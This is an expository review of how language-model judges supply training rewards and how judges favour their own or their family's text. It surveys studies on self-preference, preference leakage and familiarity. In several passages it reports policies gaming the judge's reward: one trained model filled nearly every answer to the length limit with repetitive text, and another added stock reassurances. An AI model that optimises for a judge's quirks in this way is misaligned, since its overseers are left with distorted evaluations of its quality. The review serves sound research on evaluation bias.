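# Language-model judges as reward sources and the drift of trained models toward the judge's style

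## How a language model comes to supply the reward

A language-model judge is a language model that rates the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to compare finished systems and to train new ones. During training, the new model produces answers, the judge rates them, and each update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. The judge does work that paid human raters used to do, at a fraction of the cost. But a judge that overrates text resembling its own could pass that preference on to every model it helps train, and developers who rely on the same few judges might end up with models that write alike.

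### Policies, rewards and preference labels

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to any prompt. This distribution is called the policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through trial and reward. The reward is a number that scores one answer to one prompt, and training shifts probability toward answers with higher rewards.

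A program can often compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so developers collect preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater found better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The label doesn't record why, so the reason could have been the name, the caveat or the length.

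Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such labels into a reward. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of a next-token prediction, so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts the label. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when A's reward is one point higher. The developers then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

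### From human ratings to AI feedback

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. To train a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, while the model supplied 182,831 for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the assistant wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. A feedback model then received the prompt, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to pick what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to "A" and "B" as a soft label, such as 0.7 to 0.3, instead of recording only which response won. They fitted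 a reward model to the human and AI labels together and ran reinforcement learning against it. They called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants significantly more harmless than assistants from ordinary RLHF. But when training ran too long, the assistant began adding stock reassurance to most of its answers to hostile prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is an early case of optimization reinforcing a particular phrase, though it is not evidence that the phrase came from the feedback model.

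Because Bai and colleagues had mixed human and AI labels, their study could not show whether AI labels alone would do as well. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small versions of PaLM 2, some on human labels and some on labels from the large version. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to a supervised baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time; on helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. The large model's labels agreed with human preferences on summarization 78% of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with one another. Lee and colleagues estimated that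 AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation. They also warned that a judge's biases could pass into its labels and that training could then amplify them. Their evaluations would not have detected a change in style that the evaluators did not mind.

Using a language model to supply the reward is now routine. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call human or AI feedback the predominant approach for tasks whose answers nobody can check directly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the model being trained on such tasks also judges its own answers.

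### The forms a judge's reward takes

A judge can supply the training signal by choosing between two answers, as in Constitutional AI. The choice alone gives one bit of information per pair, and a soft label adds how strongly the judge favored one answer. The order of the answers can affect the choice, so Lee and colleagues had the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

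Scoring one answer at a time is simpler to run during training. Lee and colleagues prompted the judge for a mark from 1 to 10 and took the average of all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Liu, Yu and colleagues did the same on a scale from 0 to 9. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4. Two answers that would both get a 7 if the judge wrote out a single mark can receive rewards of 7.1 and 7.3, so the reward preserves slight preferences that rounding would remove.

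A rubric breaks the verdict into a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had strong models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, with weights such as 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. A smaller judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, checked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. The policy receives only this score, with no information about which criterion the answer missed. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a finer-grained version for research reports, in which the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4.

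Specific criteria ought to leave a judge less room for taste than an open question about quality, but the variant that did best for Gunjal and colleagues restored some of that room by having the judge read the rubric and then give one overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, this variant beat plain 1–10 scoring by up to 31% in relative terms. The judge in both training and that test was gpt-4o-mini, so the trained model could have benefited from the same quirk of the judge in both. The experiment in *Rubricon* (2026) has the same weakness, because Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a Qwen model both during training and afterwards.

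The reward carries far more information when it is the judge's log-likelihood of the answer. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes an answer, and developers compare the probability it gave each token with the probability the judge (called the teacher in this literature) would have given that token at that point. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method as a kind of reinforcement learning. If the policy gave a token 0.2 and the judge gives it 0.4, the difference in logarithms is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the judge gives it 0.05, the difference is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. DeepSeek used a fuller version to merge more than ten specialist models into one, comparing the two distributions over the entire vocabulary at every position.

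In this form, the reward rises by construction with familiarity, which is how probable a text is under a given model, measured by average log-likelihood per token. It is an empirical question whether the judge also favours more probable text when the reward comes from choices, scores or rubrics.

Finally, developers can put a separate reward model between the judge and the policy, as Bai and colleagues did. The judge labels a batch of answer pairs once, and the reward model learns to predict those labels and then gives each of the policy's answers a single score. The judge's style preferences affect the policy only to the extent that the reward model learned them, but the reward model adds errors of its own. It also becomes outdated as the policy changes, because it learned from the early policy's answers. When Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and let a judge of the same size score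 answers directly, evaluators preferred the result to the supervised baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the reward model was used.

### What training does with the reward

Maximizing the reward alone tends to go wrong, since the policy can wander into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage of training:

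$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π samples, r the reward and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, so the judge's reward dominates when β is small. In practice the penalty can be very weak. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.001, and Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the penalty because it did not improve results.

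Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to pursue this objective. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The policy generates four answers (Liu, Yu and colleagues used eight), and the judge scores them 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2. The mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages: −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update raises the probability of every token in the fourth answer and lowers that of every token in the first, with a cap on the credit for changing a token's probability in a single step. The policy then generates new answers and the cycle repeats.

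All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so when the advantage is positive, training makes an opening pleasantry more likely along with the sound explanation that follows it. The division also removes the scale of the scores, so marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8 would have produced the same advantages. If the four answers are equally good, a slight difference in how the judge scores their style can determine the whole update.

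*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs with a simple cross-entropy loss and needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. For each pair, DPO divides the preferred answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference and takes the logarithm. It then subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer and multiplies the difference by β to get m. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), and it falls as m grows.

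Say the judge preferred answer B to answer A. At the start, the policy equals the reference, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training then makes B twice as likely as before and A half as likely. With β at 0.1, m is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. The factor that scales the update on this pair, 1 − σ(m), falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. When β is small, a single verdict therefore keeps changing the policy long after the policy has begun to shift toward B.

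### Learning from scores and learning from text

When a judge supplies the reward, the policy trains on its own samples. The judge's prose never enters the training data, even when the judge reasons at length before giving a score. Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's answers, by contrast, raises the probability of each token the judge wrote, so similarity of style is unsurprising. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes the aim of fine-tuning on expert demonstrations in general as a model whose responses resemble the expert's. With rewards alone, the judge's style can reach the policy only through selection, which requires that some of the policy's samples already lean toward that style and that the judge rate them higher.

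Cui and colleagues measured how far selection can change a policy. In two successful runs on competition mathematics, training made correct answers much easier to sample, and in one run accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But the untrained policy could already solve 73 of the problems when given up to 1,024 attempts at each, and the trained policies solved 65 and 63 of those same 73. The judge's feedback had changed how often the policy produced good answers it could already produce. Style may not behave exactly like mathematics, and repeated rounds of sampling can move a policy some way from its starting point, but the judge can still only reinforce answers that the policy samples.

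A judge's reward also does not have to move the policy toward the judge's own style. In another run by Cui and colleagues, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged a smaller related model, the policy. Of the judge's own answers, 2.1% hit the length limit and none were severely repetitive. But the judge gave high marks to rambling during training, and afterward 99.4% of the policy's answers hit the limit and 38% were severely repetitive.

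Training pipelines often combine model-written text with model-made labels. Before its reinforcement-learning stage, Constitutional AI fine-tuned the assistant on responses that a model had criticized and rewritten. DPO can also train a model on other models' text, because its preference pairs don't have to come from the model being trained. The preference data for Tulu 3, an open training recipe that Liu, Yu and colleagues drew on, includes answers from a pool of other models as well as from the policy. If such a pool includes the judge or a closely related model, the policy trains on that model's text as well as on the judge's labels. A trained model's resemblance to its judge is therefore evidence about rewards only if the developers kept the judge's text out of the training data.

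### The argument for drift toward the judge

The argument that judges' rewards pull models toward the judges' style, and toward one another, depends on five premises. Each can be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. Judges overrate text like their own, giving it higher marks than its quality warrants.
2. This preference shows in how they rank the policy's samples, which may differ from one another much less than the judge's prose differs from another model's.
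3. Optimization moves the policy in the direction of the preference, far enough to matter, in spite of the KL penalty and of everything else the judge rewards.
4. Shared judges therefore make models alike, including models from different developers with different starting points.
5. Different judges differ enough in taste for a variety of them to help, because their preferences partly cancel when developers combine them or when each developer picks its own.

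## Self-preference and how it is told apart from better answers

The argument for drift starts from the claim that judges overrate text like their own. Researchers have mostly tested the narrowest form of this claim, in which a judge rates its own answers. A judge that prefers its own answer to another model's may be biased, but it may also have written the better answer, and much of the research is about telling these explanations apart.

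Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression to separate it from other influences on a score. Slightly simplified, the score s that judge j gives to an answer by model m is

$$s=\delta_j+\beta_j\,q+\gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m=j]+\lambda_j\,\mathbf{1}[m\text{ is a relative of }j]+\varepsilon$$

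Here q is the answer's quality, β_j is how closely the judge's scores follow quality, γ_j is self-preference, and ε is noise. Each bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, and a judge does not count as its own relative. If β_j is 0.8, γ_j is 0.25 and δ_j is zero, an answer of quality 0.5 scores 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

Four other things can look like self-preference. A judge that writes better answers than other models correctly gives its own answers higher scores, through β_j q. A judge with a large δ_j gives high scores to every model's answers, including its own. Family preference, λ_j, raises the scores of models that share the judge's developer, lineage or training data. Finally, a judge may react to a label that names the author, regardless of the text. The equation has no term for labels, so researchers usually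 hide the author's name unless they want to test its effect.

Nobody can observe quality, q, directly, so each measure of self-preference either uses a substitute for it or is designed to work without one.

### Win rates and human labels

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin, so its high win rate alone doesn't show favoritism. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above 18.8% of the competing ones. Its answers were the weakest of the eight, so even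 that low figure could include some favoritism.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) uses human labels as the standard. Its measure is the judge's rate of agreement with people on pairs where people preferred the judge's own answer, minus its rate of agreement on pairs where they preferred the other model's answer. A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores zero.

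The data came from early conversations on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's answer (0.425). This gap of 0.520 was the largest among eight judges, all of which are now outdated. Three small open models (versions of Pythia, Dolly and StableLM) had negative gaps, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

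The measure goes wrong when human labels contain mistakes. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 1,000 pairs and always identifies the better one. Its own answer is better in 800 pairs, and human raters choose wrongly 20% of the time. The raters prefer the judge's answer in 680 pairs, 640 where it is better and 40 where they are mistaken. The judge agrees with them in the 640, a rate of 0.941. They prefer the other model's answer in 320 pairs, but wrongly in 160 of those, so the judge agrees in only the other 160, a rate of 0.5. The gap is 0.44 even though the judge has no self-preference.

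The same explanation could account for GPT-4's counts. People preferred its answer in 88% of the pairs, so if raters made mistakes in just 7.5% of pairs, a judge that never erred would show a gap of about 0.56. Human raters are probably less reliable than that, since the annotators in Lee and colleagues' summarization work agreed with one another only about 78% of the time. GPT-4 may well have favored itself, but we can't tell from the 0.520 gap how much came from self-preference and how much from bad labels.

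The regression removes the effect of leniency. Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied it to 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three trained annotators. They found positive self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and negative self-preference in Llama 3 8B. Noisy human ratings can bias this method too, because they flatten the estimated link between quality and score. If a judge writes better answers than the other models, γ_j absorbs some of the quality that the annotators missed.

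### Gold judgments

Human labels are also expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced them with "gold judgments", the majority verdicts of three strong models unrelated to the judges under test. The DBG score is the win rate of a judge's answers under its own verdicts minus their win rate under the gold judgments. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers had a win rate of 52.3% against those of a similarly sized Llama model when Qwen was the judge, and 54.5% under the gold judgments, so Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers. In a check on 100 items, the gold judgments matched human annotators' choices 74% of the time.

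The DBG score fell with size, from 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased, but the same pattern can appear if smaller models are worse at judging. If a weak model wins 8% of its comparisons under the gold judgments but picks winners at random, it will award itself about 50% and get a DBG score of about 42 without favoring its own answers.

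### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions allow a firmer test, because a program can check which answer is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven models and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time, so most of its apparent self-preference was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on a test of factual knowledge. Stronger judges gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

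That still doesn't isolate self-preference. A model that failed to solve a problem may also fail to recognize the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's. Suppose a judge gives a 50% probability to voting for its own wrong answer over a correct one, and 45% to voting for another model's wrong answer on the same problem. Then only five percentage points can be due to the judge having written the answer itself.

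The swap removed most of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier lines of work, including both studies by Chen and colleagues, using 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no remaining self-preference or undervalued itself, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

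The self-preference that remained after the control varied by model and task. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers at a raw rate of 54%, and an excess of 20 points remained after the control. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23 points on factual questions but none on mathematics. The control also reversed the apparent effect of size on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that Chen, Wang and colleagues had used. The smallest Qwen model's rate of voting for its own inferior answers fell from 50% to an excess of about zero, as expected if it had been guessing, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept an excess of 9 points.

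The 10.4% may understate the problem for training. The replacement answers came from other language models, and some may have resembled the judge's own. A judge that favors a whole style of answer will also favor replacements in that style, so the subtraction will remove part of the preference that matters for drift. The control measures only how much authorship adds to the judge's preference for similar text.

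Self-preference also appears in checklist grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even with criteria that a program could verify. Twelve judges decided whether answers met each criterion. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it marked failed criteria as met. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models, which cancels general leniency. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

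On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test the program had to pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 still gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so the ratio is less alarming than it sounds. A judge would have a ratio of 20 if it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own. GPT-5 may also have misread a task in the same way when writing the program and when judging it. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. Bias was considerably worse when judges chose between two answers than when they used checklists or numerical scores, so the form of the reward may affect how much self-preference enters training.

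Findings are mixed on whether asking a judge to reason first reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often after writing out their reasoning, and less often still when the judge was a model trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found inconsistent effects, including more self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

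### Holding the answer fixed

In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues did not need a correct answer because they compared judges instead of answers. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the seven outside judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

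All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions in a list of eight (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Own-answer win rate | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
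| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate but less than a third of the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It scored other models' answers even more harshly than its own, so comparing raw scores can hide self-preference.

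The bias did not depend on the scoring criteria. When judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, the bias was 1.26 positions. It was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges read.

Each outside judge also favors its own answer, which pushes the others down and slightly inflates the measure. The win rates in the table average 65%, which puts a judge's own answer at an average position of about 3.4, compared with the 4.5 expected without favoritism. So about 1.07 of the 1.22 positions comes from judges promoting their own answers, and the rest comes from judges demoting other models' answers.

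A more serious difficulty is that judges scoring the same answer may apply different standards. If one model's standard for a good medical answer is that it lists every exception, that model will write such answers and also rank them highly. Other judges may rank them lower without being right. Because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, the study cannot show whose standards were better. That matters a great deal to someone choosing a medical model, but less for a policy in training, because the reward favors the judge's kind of answer in either case.

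This also helps explain why the bias can look so large here when so little of it remained in the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues. They tested mostly older models and subtracted the judge's preference for other models' inferior answers. Answer Rank Bias subtracts only other judges' assessments, so any preference peculiar to the judge remains in the figure.

### Judges that undervalue their own answers

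The same judge can favor itself on one task and mark itself down on another. Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, whose medical criteria include tone and communication. GPT-5 favored itself there, with a ratio of 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick (0.71), Llama 4 Scout (0.80) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90) were harder on their own failures than on those of unrelated models, though all three had favored themselves on LiveCodeBench. The HealthBench figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of five judges, including Llama 4 Maverick.

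Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, favored itself across a mixture of questions and news summaries. But on news summaries alone, Roytburg and colleagues found it about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. A judge's self-preference on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what it will reward in a different kind of training.

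### Hidden names and visible labels

In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 questions with each answer's model named, and the judges' average bias toward their own answers fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. If judges favored their own answers because of who wrote them, the names should have strengthened the bias, so most of the preference must come from something in the text itself.

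*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that labels can still have a strong effect, using material that contained no model-written prose. Ten current models each chose 20 story elements, such as an event or a character trait, from a fixed list of 200, then rated the resulting sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average marks. The overall preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's choices and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly the same marks to everything.

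They then took sets that a judge had scored similarly and labeled them as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. The label "your own" raised an identical set's score by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true. Compared with unlabeled scores, six judges both raised scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered scores for sets labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other model" label. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at 0.20 points out of ten on the overall score, and the label slightly lowered feasibility scores.

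The two studies are compatible because a model's name is a different cue from the words "your own". A judge may not recognize its own name, and names carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite work by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude appeared to favor itself and Gemini appeared to be biased against itself.

The unlabeled results matter more for training. The judge in Constitutional AI, for instance, was not told who wrote the answers. A label effect could still occur when a prompt asks a model to grade or improve "your previous answer".

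### Family preference

The policy being trained is seldom the judge itself, but the two often come from the same model family, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2. A judge's preference for outputs from its own family may therefore affect training more often than self-preference in the strict sense.

Self-preference is easy to mismeasure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pair of families on each of 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and other families' answers 46.0% on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. This comparison alone would suggest that the Qwen judge is heavily biased and the Yi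 judge is impartial.

But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly, with 54.4% support for Qwen and 42.1% for Yi, so each family gained 7.6 points from its own judge. The uncorrected measure mostly tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' ratings of the same family's answers, all four families showed a preference for their own answers, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7.

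Human labels for 248 of the pairs did not account for the judges' self-preference, although the annotators often disagreed with one another. The judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which protects the estimate of self-preference from order effects but probably makes it too small. Part of the preference correlated with how familiar the text was to the judge.

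Other studies found less uniform results. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favored answers from their own model families, but found no such preference in Llama or Mistral judges. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did, but one of those two answers was always the judge's own.

### Preference leakage

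Models can also become related through training data. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because that model learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by fine-tuning copies of the same small model, called students, on answers from different large models. In the main experiment with Mistral 7B, one student learned from 30,000 answers by GPT-4o and another from Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to the same prompts. Both large models then judged the students against each other.

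The leakage score is a relative figure. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, the average is 50%. Its teacher's verdict is 10 points above that, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. Li and colleagues varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training text:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training text | Average leakage score |
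|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was a student of the judge, given the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Writer was a student of the judge, given different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4o wrote and GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series (for example, GPT-4o wrote and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance settings, the researchers trained a new student on answers written by an earlier one, so the new student never saw the judge's text. The judge favored it nearly as much as a student trained directly on the judge's text. The drop to 2.8% may not be entirely due to distance, because the judges from the older series were also weaker and may have been less consistent.

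The score compares only two judges, so it can miss a bias they share. It was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers and judges. This could mean that neither favored its own student, or that they had similar preferences and overrated both students. Each showed substantial leakage when paired with Gemini.

When asked to identify which texts came from their students, the judges did about as well as random guessing, while a small classifier trained for the task attributed 82% of the answers to the right student. Evidently a judge can reward traces of its own writing that it cannot identify when asked.

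These students were trained directly on model-written answers. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a student on human-written answers, had it produce pairs of responses, and trained it by DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between them. The average leakage score was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the score for students trained on the judge's own text.

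## What judges find attractive in text like their own

A user on Chatbot Arena asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 Turbo simply listed items such as jeans, blueberries and a shirt. GPT-4 first explained that it was a language model and could not see physical objects, then gave its list. The human rater preferred the plain list. When the two models judged the answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo also preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues present this as a typical case of self-preference. Both lists were good, so the preamble probably decided the choice.

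GPT-4 may have favored the preamble because it recognized its own writing. It may also have favored it because the text was easy to predict, in which case it would have favored the same words from any author. Another possibility is that it was responding to a style that chat models share, with caveats and tidy structure. Or it may have learned in training to value qualities such as admitting one's limits, and to reward answers that express them. Researchers have traced some values of this kind to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of general text.

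These explanations make different predictions, and they would move a policy in different directions.

| What the judge responds to | What should follow | Where it would draw a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of its own writing | The preference disappears when the judge does not take the text for its own | Toward this judge in particular |
| Familiarity | Equally probable answers do equally well, whoever wrote them | Toward whatever this judge finds probable, which is partly its own style and partly common to all chat models |
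| A style shared by chat models | Judges favor model-written text over human text, but not their own text over other models' | Toward generic chatbot prose |
| Values from pretraining | Judges built on different base models favor different content, even after identical further training | Toward the judge's model family, in what answers say more than in how they say it |

Recognition would also be slow to take effect, because a policy that writes nothing like the judge gets no reward from it until some of its samples pass for the judge's own. The other three preferences could reward small steps toward the judge's style from the first update.

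### Recognition

The recognition explanation dates from 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. According to the summary in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), the models could identify their own outputs to some extent, and those that were better at this favored their own outputs more. Wataoka and colleagues point out that the study had no human evaluators for comparison. The correlation could also come from familiarity. If a judge takes familiar text to be its own and also rates familiar text highly, recognition and self-preference will rise together without one causing the other.

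Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then compared self-preference for the judges' own answers that they recognized and those they did not. On LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for recognized answers and 0.72 for unrecognized ones, where 1 means no self-preference. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval, where the difference was not statistically significant.

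Pombal and colleagues read this as support for the recognition explanation, but the cause could run the other way. A judge may identify a program as its own because it has judged the program correct. The low ratio for programs that judges failed to recognize as their own fits this reading. If recognition only raised an answer's score, judges should have treated unrecognized answers like other models' answers, with a ratio near 1. Instead, judges were harsher on them.

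Other results make it unlikely that judges favor their own text mainly because they recognize it. Ansari and colleagues found slightly less bias when they named the author of each medical answer, and they describe the bias as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition of it. In the preference-leakage experiments, judges favored their students' text even though they could not identify it when asked. Chae and colleagues found that the words "your own" raise a score, but a policy's samples are not normally labeled that way for the judge.

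### Familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. The lower a text's perplexity, the more familiar it is to the model. If a model gives the tokens of a text an average log-likelihood of −0.69, the perplexity is about 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, computed the perplexity of each answer under the judge, and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity. Within each group, it compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. People also tend to prefer clear, predictable prose to garbled prose, so a judge's preference for low perplexity is weak evidence of bias unless it is stronger than theirs. Four of the six judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and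 a version of Pythia) had a stronger preference than people did. StableLM showed no clear preference for low perplexity, and Dolly's was doubtful.

The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those between two other models. For every judge except Dolly and StableLM, choices depended on perplexity in much the same way in both groups, so at equal perplexity it made little difference who had written the answer. On average, all six models' own answers were also more predictable to them than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a by-product of familiarity, because a judge favors predictable text and its own text tends to be predictable to it.

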